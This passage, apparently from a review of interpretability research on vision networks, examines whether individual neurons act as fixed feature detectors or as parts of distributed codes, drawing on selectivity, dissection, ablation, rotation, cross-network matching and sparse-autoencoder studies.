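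Gale and colleagues also looked at a few neurons in newer networks. Network Dissection, a method that compares feature maps with labelled regions of images, had identified the best bus neurons in three versions of GoogLeNet and VGG-16. Their precision for buses was 0, 0.27 and 0.53. Gale and colleagues conclude that convolutional classifiers don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

They acknowledge that this depends partly on how we define a detector. One standard they consider reasonable is that a neuron has more hits than misses, and more hits than false alarms, at some threshold. Neuron 1199 fails this standard at both thresholds in the table. The conclusion is well supported for AlexNet and more tentative for the other networks.

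A neuron can still be useful without being a detector. Gale and colleagues accept that neuron 1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. They also mention an ablation study in which removing the most selective neurons tended to harm recognition of the matching classes most.

A later layer can combine several such neurons. Suppose three neurons each have a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 8 per cent, and their errors are independent. A neuron in the next layer that fires only when all three are on would catch 73 per cent of the monarchs, or 905 photographs. It would let in 0.05 per cent of the others, or 369 photographs. It would therefore meet the standard, although none of its three inputs does. (In a real network, the errors would probably be correlated, so combining neurons would help less.)

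A group of neurons like this is a distributed code for monarchs, but each neuron in it could still detect a fixed feature. Neuron 1199, for example, might respond to a pattern of orange and black in every photograph that contains it. The signal-detection results therefore count against a local code for ImageNet's classes, but not against fixed features. The 59 monarchs in the top 60 are evidence against the claim by Dou and colleagues that fully connected neurons have no fixed features. If the neuron only followed its input, we wouldn't expect one class out of a thousand to fill almost all of the top places.

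Gale and colleagues also asked people to judge images made by activation maximisation. Each participant saw panels of 100 images for one neuron at a time and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of participants said yes for 4.3 per cent of neurons in the last convolutional layer, 3.1 per cent in fc6, the first fully connected layer, and 59.3 per cent in the output layer. By this measure, the last convolutional layer and fc6 hardly differ. We can't use this test to work out how many hidden neurons have fixed features, because participants had to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture.

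### Averaging the strongest crops

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, used the strongest responses to make a picture of each neuron. They studied the five convolutional layers of VGG-M, a network trained on ImageNet. For each neuron, they took up to 100 crops that activated it most, each the size of its receptive field, and averaged them pixel by pixel. The result, which they call the neuron feature, is

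NF = (1/N) × (w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + w_N I_N)

where I₁ to I_N are the crops and each weight w is the neuron's response to that crop divided by its strongest response to any image. To be included, a crop had to produce at least 70 per cent of the strongest response.

Many of the averages are surprisingly clear. They show coloured edges in the first layer, textures, blobs and curves in the second, and things like dog faces, cars and flowers in deeper layers. But every layer also has neurons whose averages are a blur.

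Rafegas and colleagues used each average to calculate how selective the neuron is for a particular colour. About 40 per cent of neurons in the first layer and 30 per cent in the second were colour-selective, compared with about 20 per cent in deeper layers.

They also calculated a class index, (N − M)/(N − 1), where N is the number of crops and M is the number of classes they come from. For 100 crops, the index is 1 if they all come from one class, 0.81 if they come from 20 classes, and 0.61 if they come from 40. The early layers had no class-selective neurons. In the third layer, about 5 per cent of neurons were quite selective, and in the fifth, more than half had an index above 0.6. Class selectivity therefore increased with depth, the opposite of the trend for colour.

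The class index has some of the same weaknesses as precision. With about 1,300 training photographs per class, a neuron with an index of 1 could miss more than 90 per cent of its class. The index also does not reflect how the crops are divided among the classes. It is 0.61 whether 61 of the crops show ladybirds and the other 39 each come from a different class, or each of 40 classes supplies two or three crops.

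Rafegas and colleagues speculate that neurons with sharp averages could be closer to a local code, while those with blurred averages could be part of a distributed one. A blurred average means that the crops differ, but they can differ only because the same thing appears in different places, sizes or poses.

For example, a neuron might take a row of four pixels as input and respond whenever exactly one is bright. The crops that activate it most strongly are 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. Their average is 0.25 at every pixel, which is plain grey, although the neuron has a single preference and could serve as a local code for "one bright dot". The texture neurons that Cadena and colleagues found in VGG-19 are real examples.

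A clear average image also does not show that a neuron is part of a local code for classes. The first-layer averages show sharp edges, but edges occur in photographs of every class, so these neurons form a distributed code for classes. Rafegas and colleagues found no class selectivity in this layer. They propose both a clear average and a high class index as signs of a local code, but the first layer has only the clear averages.

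A fairer test would group similar crops and align them before averaging. If the group averages were sharp and showed the same thing in different positions, misalignment would explain the original blur. If they showed unrelated things, the neuron would be more likely to be part of a distributed code.

### Why the number of facets can rise or fall with depth

A single average is also a problem if a neuron responds to several different things. In *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sadeghi (2018) therefore broke the 100 patches that activated each neuron most strongly into eight component pictures. The study covered the 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. Sadeghi took similar-looking components as a sign that the neuron was single-faceted, and different-looking ones as a sign that it was multi-faceted.

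To score the neurons, Sadeghi counted how many of the 100 patches came from each ImageNet class. The more evenly a neuron's patches were spread over many classes, the higher its multi-faceted score. The share of single-faceted neurons grew with depth, while the share of multi-faceted ones fell. Neurons with high scores also tended to have blurred components.

Nguyen and colleagues use the word "facet" differently from Sadeghi, so their result seems to contradict this one. They saw no noticeable facets in the first two convolutional layers and more in higher ones. An edge detector responds to photographs from hundreds of classes, so it is multi-faceted in Sadeghi's sense, although the patches it responds to all show the same edge. A "grocery store" neuron responds to shopfronts and to rows of fruit, but these belong to one class, so it is single-faceted for Sadeghi and multi-faceted for Nguyen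 and colleagues. Both trends can be true of the same network. As depth increases, the images that activate a neuron most strongly come from fewer classes but look less alike.

The size of Sadeghi's effect is hard to judge, because the average multi-faceted score was 0.53 and the highest only 0.63, before rescaling.

The studies by Sadeghi and by Rafegas and colleagues looked only at convolutional layers. *Neurons Activation Visualization and Information Theoretic Analysis* (Wang and Chen, 2019) reports a similar trend for fully connected layers in small networks for MNIST and CIFAR. Wang and Chen fed in images from one class at a time and measured how activity spread over the neurons of each layer. In the well-trained networks, images of one class activated fewer neurons in deeper layers, and the set of active neurons became more stable from image to image. This fits poorly with the idea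 that fully connected neurons simply follow the input.

However, this measurement depends on the scale of the outputs. Wang and Chen used the softmax function, which turns outputs into shares that add up to 1 and exaggerates large differences. Outputs of 1 and 0.5 become 62 and 38 per cent, while outputs of 10 and 5 become 99.3 and 0.7 per cent. Deeper layers would look more concentrated even if their outputs were only larger. The stability of the pattern within a class is more informative than the degree of concentration.

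### Neurons tuned to single training images

In the strictest sense, an "input-specific" neuron would respond to one training image and hardly to any other. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) designed a score for this in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*. They mainly studied self-supervised networks, which learn without labels. SimCLR, a common method, trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs.

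Their score for a neuron, called UnitMem, works as follows:

1. Make ten altered copies of each training image, for example by cropping them or changing their colours, and average the neuron's output over the copies.
2. Find the image with the highest average, μ_max.
3. Average the neuron's output over all the other images to get μ_rest.
4. Calculate (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

This is the class selectivity formula with single images in place of classes. A neuron that responds equally to all images scores 0, and one that responds to a single image scores 1.

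A high UnitMem score doesn't prove that a neuron has memorised an image. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 for ten images of monarchs in a set of 1,000 and 0 for the rest. Its average output for the 999 other images is 0.09, so its score is 0.98. A neuron that had memorised one monarch image would score 1.00, so UnitMem alone can barely distinguish memorisation from a fixed preference for something rare.

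Wang and colleagues offer further evidence that training images matter. They identified heavily memorised images by comparing a network trained on an image with one trained without it. These images tended to trigger the neurons with the highest scores. The scores also rose during training. When the researchers trained a single neuron further on one image, its score rose from 0.754 to 0.826, while the scores of neurons they hadn't changed stayed the same.

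They also tried to rule out general concepts, such as wheels, as the explanation for high scores. A wheel detector's score should fall when nearly every image in the set has wheels, but some neurons still had very high scores. This rules out wheels in general, but not rarer features such as one unusual kind of wheel. A direct control would be to calculate the scores on images the network never saw in training. If they were equally high, they would reflect rare features rather than memory.

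High-scoring neurons occurred at every depth. In ResNet9, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the average score for the 50 most memorised images was 0.507 in the first layer and 0.522 in the eighth. For the 50 least memorised images, the averages were 0.235 and 0.248. The choice of images therefore affected the score far more than depth did.

Whole layers have a different score, which measures how much more consistently a layer represents altered copies of an image if the network trained on that image. This score increased with depth through the convolutional layers of ResNet9, from 0.091 to 0.308. The table compares fully connected layers with other layers in networks trained on CIFAR-10.

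| Network | Other layer | Fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, block 2 | 0.028 (attention) | 0.039 |
| Vision transformer, block 12 | 0.281 (attention) | 0.303 |
| ResNet18, end of network | 0.295 (last convolution) | 0.224 |
| ResNet50, end of network | 0.335 (last convolution) | 0.266 |

In the transformer, fully connected layers memorise more than attention layers, which mix information between patches of the image. Each fully connected layer added 0.011 to 0.023 to the score, compared with 0.006 to 0.009 for each attention layer. In the ResNets, however, the score dropped in the final fully connected layer. These results don't support a general rule that fully connected layers are more input-specific. A transformer also applies the same fully connected weights to every patch, so its fully connected layers are more like a convolution with a very small filter than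 like the layers Dou and colleagues studied.

The comparison with ordinary classifiers is more relevant to the 2023 claim. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet9 on CIFAR-100 twice, once as a classifier with labels and once by self-supervision without them. For each neuron, they compared UnitMem with the equivalent score for classes. In the self-supervised network, most neurons in every layer scored higher for single images. In the classifier, neurons in the first layers leaned slightly towards single images, but most neurons in later layers scored higher for classes.

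Comparing the two scores favours UnitMem, because a neuron's output for its strongest single image is always at least as high as its average output for any class. Suppose a neuron's average output is 5 for the 100 images of its preferred class and 1 for the 9,900 others, and its highest output is 10. Its class score is 0.67 and its UnitMem is 0.81, although it clearly prefers the class. A higher UnitMem is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is tuned to single images. The reversal in the classifier, where the class score is higher, is stronger evidence of tuning to a class. It can only occur if the other images of the class activate the neuron more on average than images from outside the class do. The neuron needn't respond to the whole class, since a neuron that fires for one bus in ten would also have a higher class score than UnitMem. So in the kind of network that Dou and colleagues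 studied, training with labels seems to push later neurons towards responding to a class, or part of one, rather than to single inputs.

Kasliwal, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025), in *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models*, later applied UnitMem to transformers that generate images. They gave the models the first part of a training image and counted how many images the models completed almost exactly. In one model, halving the weights of the 10 per cent of neurons with the highest UnitMem scores reduced this number from 672 to 110. Image quality fell only slightly, so the score seems to find neurons that help to reproduce particular images. In another model, the number fell from 75 to 26, but quality got much worse, so general damage may explain part of the drop. Generating images is also a different task from classifying them, and may require a model to store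 far more detail.

### Testing a label on new images

All these scores describe responses to images that researchers already have. A label based on them is a hypothesis that we can test by making new images that fit the label. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* with a method called SIEVE, which they apply to the layer just before the output.

SIEVE first checks whether a neuron responds much more strongly to some images than to a typical one. It divides the neuron's output at the 99th percentile by its median output and keeps the neuron if the ratio is above a threshold, which Ji and colleagues set at 10. It then takes the 20 images that activate the neuron most strongly, crops each to the most active region, and groups similar crops. CLIP picks two labels for each group from a fixed list. Finally, an image generator creates pictures for each label, and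 SIEVE measures the activation rate, which is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99 per cent of the original photographs do.

The images that most strongly activated neuron 162 in a ResNet-18 suggested two labels, "curly dense coat" and one about small round beards. Pictures of curly coats had an activation rate of 0.98, while pictures for the other label had a rate of 0.26. Without this comparison, there would have been little reason to reject the second label.

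Across a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, SIEVE's labels had an average activation rate of 86.3 per cent, compared with 57.9 per cent for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier labelling method. But SIEVE discards labels with below-average rates and recalculates the average, which automatically raises it. Without this step, the average was 72.9 per cent, which is a fairer comparison and still a clear improvement over CLIP-Dissect.

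The activation rate measures how often a neuron responds strongly to pictures of its label, which the top images alone can't show. It tells us less about what else activates the neuron. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 photographs, 50 from each class, and 500 of them exceed the 99 per cent threshold. Even if a neuron responded strongly to all 50 photographs of one class, the other 450 photographs above the threshold would be from other classes. Generated pictures also show more than the label describes. A picture of a curly coat probably shows a whole dog, and the neuron might respond to the dog's face.

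The first step of SIEVE addresses the more basic problem that some neurons may have no clear function to label. Ji and colleagues give the example of neuron 144, whose responses are scattered and whose most strongly activating images show no consistent pattern. Most labelling methods would still give it a label, because every neuron has 20 images that activate it most strongly. Ji and colleagues don't report how many neurons are like this.

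## What ablation, change of basis and comparison between networks say about local and distributed codes

A neuron with no clear label, like the one that Ji and colleagues couldn't describe, can still carry information as part of a group. Whether a neuron's picture changes with the input doesn't determine whether its layer uses a local or a distributed code. The picture depends on which patterns drive that one neuron, while the code depends on how many neurons represent each thing and how many things each neuron helps to represent. All four combinations of a fixed or changing picture with a local or distributed code are possible. In this table, the things are the classes the network has to tell apart.

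| | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| The same pattern always drives the neuron | A template neuron for the letter R, in a network that reads one printed typeface | A first-layer neuron for vertical edges |
| Different patterns drive the neuron | The "grocery store" output neuron | The neuron that fires for dogs' ears and for car wheels |

The edge neuron is a fixed detector, but vertical edges appear in images of every class, so only the pattern across many such neurons can show which class is present. The "grocery store" neuron, by contrast, responds to very different pictures but represents one class.

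Evidence about whether a code is local or distributed therefore has to come from several neurons at once. Researchers have combined the activations of neurons in a layer, removed some of the neurons, and compared separately trained networks. They again usually count a whole feature map as one neuron.

### Random directions

A layer of 256 neurons turns a picture into 256 numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in this space corresponds to a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. If individual neurons have a special meaning, most other directions should be harder to interpret.

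Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found no such difference between individual neurons and random weighted sums of neurons. For each neuron or sum they examined, they picked out the images that gave it the highest outputs, using images that the network hadn't trained on. In a convolutional network for MNIST, the top digits for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random sum shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs for neurons and for random sums looked about equally coherent. They concluded that the layer as a whole, rather than its individual neurons, seems to hold most of the meaning.

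They judged the images by eye, without a score, and looked only at the strongest responses. This makes the test too easy to pass. Suppose a layer has a dog neuron and a car neuron, and a direction adds 0.8 times the first to 0.6 times the second. Photographs that give the dog neuron an output of 10 score 8 on this direction, and photographs that give the car neuron an output of 10 score 6. If there are enough strong dog photographs, they take all the top places, and the direction looks like a dog detector even though it also responds to cars. An ordinary dog photograph that gives the dog neuron an output of 5 scores 4, which is less than a strong car photograph.

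### Labelling neurons and rotating the layer

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a score. They assembled a dataset in which people had marked where almost 1,200 concepts appear, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. The method treats each neuron (here a feature map) as an attempt to outline a concept:

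1. Run all the images through the network and record the neuron's feature map for each one.
2. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark the area above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the area that the neuron and the human label share by the area that either of them covers, added up over the dataset. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
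5. Call the neuron a detector if its best IoU is above 0.04, and label it with that concept.

If a neuron marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 2,000, and the two areas share 300, the IoU is 300/2,700, or 0.11. The threshold of 0.04 is low, since two areas of 1,000 pixels each pass it if they share 77. But a high score is often impossible, because a neuron that marks 0.5 per cent of the total area can't score above 0.1 for a concept that covers 5 per cent. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

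They also asked people to judge the labels for an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The raters saw 15 images for each neuron, with the most active regions highlighted. The percentages below cover only the interpretable neurons, meaning those for which the raters agreed with a description from an earlier study.

| Layer | Interpretable neurons | Automatic labels that fit | Human labels that fit |
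|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 37% | 82% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 56% | 76% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 54% | 83% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 59% | 82% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 71% | 91% |

Colours and textures dominate the labels in the first two layers, and more objects and parts appear in conv5. The automatic labels work worst in conv1 because the dataset has too few concepts that suit that layer. The method therefore undercounts fixed detectors in the early layers, where the case for them is strongest.

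Bau and colleagues rotated the 256 axes of conv5 to test the claim about random directions. A rotation replaces the neurons' outputs with 256 weighted sums in directions at right angles to one another. It loses no information, since a later layer could reverse the rotation and classify every image as before. But the number of different concepts that had a detector fell by 80 per cent, and it fell gradually as the rotation increased.

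This is much better evidence than a comparison by eye, and it contradicts the earlier result for that layer. A longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both networks tested and finds that, for most concepts, the best single neuron matches the concept better than the best direction after a random rotation. However, a combination of neurons chosen for a concept might still match it better than any single neuron.

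The rotation test doesn't prove that the code is local either. A neuron can be labeled "lamp" and still miss most lamps, and several neurons can have the same label. Bau and colleagues expected the inner layers to be partly non-local. The method also needs a map of the neuron's activations to lay over the image, but a fully connected neuron outputs only a single number, so these results can't be compared directly with results for fully connected layers.

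### Why a network can't use any set of axes

Training might favour the neurons' own axes because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Bau and colleagues rotated the outputs after the ReLU, where a later layer can undo the rotation. If we rotate the pre-activations instead, the ReLUs are active for different images and some information is permanently lost.

For example, suppose two neurons have pre-activations of 1 and −1 for one picture and 2 and −2 for another. After the ReLU, the outputs are (1, 0) and (2, 0), so the next layer receives different inputs for the two pictures. Rotating the pre-activations by 45 degrees gives (0, −1.41) and (0, −2.83). The ReLU now outputs (0, 0) for both, and no later layer can recover the difference.

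Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested this in a convolutional network that had reached 92 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. They randomly rotated the first layer's pre-activations, froze that layer, and retrained the layers above it. Then they did the same with the second layer, and so on. The retrained layers couldn't make up for the rotations, and the error rose about as much as when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. The first few layers were more resistant to rotation than later ones.

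The axes therefore affect what the network can compute. But this doesn't show that each axis represents one concept, because a distributed code can also depend on which sums the ReLU sets to zero.

### How many neurons a class needs

Another way to study a code is to count the neurons it takes to recognise a class. Neuroscientists use the name "grandmother cell" for a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one complex thing, such as your grandmother's face. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) looked for such neurons in AlexNet, using photographs of 20 classes of object from the PASCAL dataset. To qualify, a neuron had to respond strongly to all the images of a class and to nothing else. In conv5, they found neurons that came close for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats.

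They then trained a linear classifier for each class on the outputs of all the conv5 filters and ranked the filters by the size of their weights. Next, they trained new classifiers on only the highest-ranked filters and counted how many filters were needed to reach 50 or 90 per cent of the performance with all of them. They repeated this for the fully connected layer fc7. These are some of the results for the network before any further training on PASCAL.

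| Class | conv5, 50% | conv5, 90% | fc7, 50% | fc7, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 | 1 | 17 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 | 1 | 31 |
| Television | 2 | 25 | 1 | 8 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 | 1 | 40 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 | 5 | 40 |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that both layers are mostly distributed, with a few neurons that resemble grandmother cells. The numbers for 90 per cent support this. But fc7 doesn't look more distributed than conv5. For most classes, it takes fewer neurons to reach half of the full performance in fc7, and after further training on PASCAL, one neuron was enough for 18 of the 20 classes. Part of the reason may be that fc7 has 4,096 neurons to choose from and conv5 has 256, so the best one is more likely to be good. (Eight classes have a count of exactly 40 at the 90 per cent level in fc7, which could be a limit of the search.)

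Agrawal and colleagues also listed the 50 most useful conv5 filters for each class and found little overlap between the lists, although related classes shared more. They took this as further evidence of a distributed code. The argument is weak, because we would also expect little overlap if each class had its own group of neurons. Some sharing was inevitable with 50 filters per class, since the 20 lists have 1,000 places and there are only 256 filters, so each filter appears in about four lists on average.

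Agrawal and colleagues' measurements of activity are more informative. About 28 per cent of the values in conv5 were above zero, compared with 16 per cent in fc6 and 22 per cent in fc7. In conv1 the share was 88 per cent, partly because max pooling discards many of the zeros. By this measure, the fully connected layers have a fairly sparse code and the first convolutional layer has a dense one. When the researchers replaced every positive output in fc7 with a 1, the average precision of the classifiers fell only from 74.1 to 73.7 per cent. A linear classifier can therefore get most of what it needs from this layer from which neurons are on, without knowing how strongly they respond.

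### Removing one neuron at a time

In an ablation study, researchers remove a neuron, usually by setting its output to zero, and measure how much worse the network performs. In a local code, with one neuron per object, removing the dog neuron should impair only the recognition of dogs. In the distributed code for four objects, neuron A is on for dogs and cups, so removing it should impair the recognition of both, though perhaps only slightly if the other neurons still distinguish them.

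In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) asked whether the most class-selective neurons are also the most important. They used a fully connected network for MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

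They also found that networks rely more on single neurons when they memorise their training images. They trained some networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. As more neurons were removed, these networks lost accuracy on the training images faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images withstood the removal of feature maps better than the five that did worst.

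Morcos and colleagues warn that studying highly selective neurons, or searching for the images that excite them most, may be misleading. They add that they measured selectivity for classes, not features. The difference matters here because a feature map for vertical edges has low class selectivity, yet removing it could harm every class. We would expect a negative correlation between class selectivity and importance in early layers if the important maps there detect fixed features that many classes share.

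Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy does not reflect most of the damage. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of places, one feature map in conv5 responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy for youth hostels by 23 percentage points and for bedrooms by 15. Since overall accuracy is the average over all the classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers it by only 23/365, or 0.06 points. Removing another map lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. More than half of the maps in conv5 caused a loss of over 10 points in at least one class when removed.

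When a neuron is removed, the largest accuracy loss among the 365 classes will look big partly by chance. With 200 test images per class, 20 more errors lower a class's accuracy by 10 points. But Zhou and colleagues have good evidence that chance isn't the whole explanation. The classes that lose the most accuracy match what the neuron responds to, as with beds and bedrooms. And when Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer, removed one random direction at a time, and rotated it back, the largest class losses were smaller than for single neurons, even though both measurements pick the worst of the same 365 classes.

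Selectivity also helped predict a neuron's effect on individual classes. The more selective a neuron was, the larger its greatest class loss tended to be. A simple model trained on neurons from three networks used selectivity scores to predict which class each neuron in two other networks mattered most for. It was right 38 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for a random guess among 365 classes.

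Removing the five neurons that mattered most for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random neurons made almost no difference. This fits a sparse code in which each class depends on a limited group of neurons and some neurons serve several classes. The bed neuron is close to a local code for beds and is also part of a distributed code for bedrooms, youth hostels and hotel rooms. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) similarly describes classifiers as breaking each kind of scene down into visual concepts that matter for it.

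How concentrated the code is also depends on training, so it isn't a fixed property of convolutional or fully connected layers. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, which keeps the network from relying on any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to half of the conv5 maps at a time, the largest class losses from removing single maps became much smaller, and far fewer maps had a label under Network Dissection. Overall accuracy was 2 per cent lower.

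A more basic weakness of ablation is that it can miss the importance of redundant neurons. Suppose two identical dog neurons feed an output neuron that needs only one of them. Removing either has no effect, but removing both makes the network miss every dog. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises this problem and points out that ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the training objective that controls how selective neurons become. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results show that networks don't need class selectivity and sometimes perform worse when they learn it. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) presents evidence that selectivity matters for learning in the first epochs (passes through the training data).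 These findings don't rule out fixed features, since a network without class-selective neurons could still contain many edge and curve detectors.

### Which neurons recur in separately trained networks

Training starts from random weights, so two networks with the same design and data end up with different weights. If neurons with the same responses appear in both, the data and the task probably favour them.

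Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks based on AlexNet, all of which reached between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. They ran the validation photographs through each network and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the same layer of another. They then matched neurons between networks in two ways. The first method matches each neuron with the one it correlates with most, even if several neurons share the same match. The second uses each neuron only once and maximises the total correlation.

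Many neurons in conv1 had a counterpart with a correlation close to 1. For others, the best correlation was only about 0.3. On average, matches were best in conv1, worst in conv4, and better again in conv5. Mutual information, which captures relationships that correlation can miss, gave similar results.

When each partner could be used only once, some neurons got a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may use six neurons to represent faces where another uses five, which leaves the sixth without a partner. Groups of neurons can also match when single neurons don't. Suppose one network has a neuron for horizontal lines (h) and one for vertical lines (v), and their outputs are uncorrelated and vary equally. Another network has two neurons whose outputs before the ReLU are (h + v)/√2 and (h − v)/√2. No neuron in one network has a correlation above 0.71 with a neuron in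 the other, but we can calculate each network's pair of outputs exactly from the other's.

Li and colleagues tested for this by predicting each neuron from a small number of neurons in the other network, and by clustering neurons from both. They found that small groups of neurons in different networks represent much the same information but divide it differently among the neurons. They describe the code as a mixture of local and slightly distributed parts.

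Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, looked for matching groups with a stricter method. They recorded each neuron's outputs over many images as a vector. A group in one network matches a group in another if every neuron's vector is close to a weighted sum of the vectors in the opposite group. The error can be at most a fixed share, ε, of the length of the neuron's vector. To find the largest match, an algorithm starts with all the neurons in both layers, drops any whose vectors it can't approximate this closely using the neurons left in the other layer, and repeats until no more drop out.

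Wang and colleagues applied this method to VGG and ResNet networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In most convolutional layers, few neurons were left in the match, and in deep networks there were almost none. Similarity was higher in layers near the input and, in networks with high accuracy, in layers near the output. Even in these layers, small groups of neurons rarely matched. Wang and colleagues attribute the similarity near the input to the shared images and the small number of weights in each filter, and the similarity near the output to the shared labels.

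The two studies use different standards for a match, which may explain their apparent disagreement. After subtracting each neuron's average activation, two neurons with a correlation of r can reproduce each other with a relative error of √(1 − r²). Most people would call a correlation of 0.9 a good match, but it gives an error of 0.44 and fails if the error limit ε is 0.4. Removing a neuron that fails can also cause others to fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect either differences between the networks or a poor measure.

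Brown and colleagues paired neurons across residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the best average match barely improved when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. For all but the narrowest networks, the match was better between two untrained networks than between two trained ones. A correlation between trained networks is therefore evidence of learning only if it is higher than the correlation between untrained copies. But when two networks shared the same frozen early blocks, their later neurons matched much better. What the early layers learn seems to influence which neurons appear later. Along with the rotation experiment, this suggests that networks need suitable axes, but that many different sets of axes are suitable.

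The good matches in conv1 support the idea that training on photographs reliably produces certain early features. But a neuron can recur in different networks without responding to a fixed pattern in different images. Every ImageNet classifier has an output neuron for grocery stores, because grocery stores are one of the labelled classes, and many different patterns can activate it. Conversely, a neuron that appears in only one network may still be a constant template. The weak matches in the middle layers therefore don't show that neurons there follow the input.

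### Several fixed features behind one neuron

A neuron can also appear to follow the input because it responds to several fixed features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) calls a neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. The features' directions can't all be at right angles, so the features interfere with one another, and the network's nonlinear steps limit this interference.

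Suppose four neurons, A to D, represent six features. Each feature turns on a different pair of neurons. Turtles turn on A and B, bells A and C, trucks A and D, chairs B and C, kites B and D, and lamps C and D. A turtle neuron in the next layer calculates A + B − C − D − 1 and applies a ReLU. The neurons for the other five features do the same with their own pairs.

| Picture | Outputs of A, B, C, D | Turtle neuron | Bell neuron |
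|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bell | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Turtle and bell | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Turtle and lamp | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The code works for any single feature and for many pairs, but a turtle and a lamp together silence all six neurons in the next layer. Superposition is therefore practical only if few features are present at once, as Elhage and colleagues also found in small artificial networks.

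Neuron A fires for three fixed features: turtles, bells and trucks. Its picture will show a turtle for one photograph and a bell for another, so it would seem to follow its input in a comparison of distances like the one from 2023. Some of the mixed neurons that Nguyen and colleagues found in fc6 and fc7 may be like this, although they also found hidden neurons in these layers whose pictures repeatedly showed one simple thing, such as an arch.

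Superposition also limits what the rotation test can find. In this example, only pairs with no neuron in common, such as turtles and lamps, have directions at right angles, so any rotated set of four axes can line up with at most two of the six features. Finding fewer detectors after a random rotation shows that random axes are worse than the neurons' own, but not that the neurons are the best description of the layer.

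A sparse autoencoder searches for the features directly. It is a small network that takes a layer's outputs x, turns them into a longer list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and uses these to produce a copy x̂ of the outputs. The feature activations are

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

and the copy is a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts the weights and the directions to minimise

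|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the activations)

The first term rewards an accurate copy, the second rewards low total activation, and λ sets the balance between them. The directions have length 1 so that the autoencoder can't lower the second term just by lengthening them.

For the turtle, the outputs are (1, 1, 0, 0). If the autoencoder used one feature for each neuron, it would need two activations of 1, totalling 2. With a feature that points along A and B together, it needs a single activation of √2, about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower for the turtle direction than for the two separate neurons.

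Gorton used a sparse autoencoder to find directions in InceptionV1 that detect several of the missing curve angles. The method also separated some mixed neurons into features with a clearer meaning. These results show that examining neurons one by one can miss stable features even in early convolutional layers, where single neurons are easiest to interpret. They don't establish how much of the mixing in fully connected layers has the same cause.

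The four-neuron example also shows why the directions may be unstable. A turtle with a lamp gives (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do a bell with a kite and a truck with a chair. Each pair reproduces the outputs with the same total activation, 2.83. If a dataset contained mostly such combinations, two autoencoders with different starting weights could learn different features and copy the layer equally well. We can test whether this happens by training several autoencoders and matching their directions, as Li and colleagues did with neurons.

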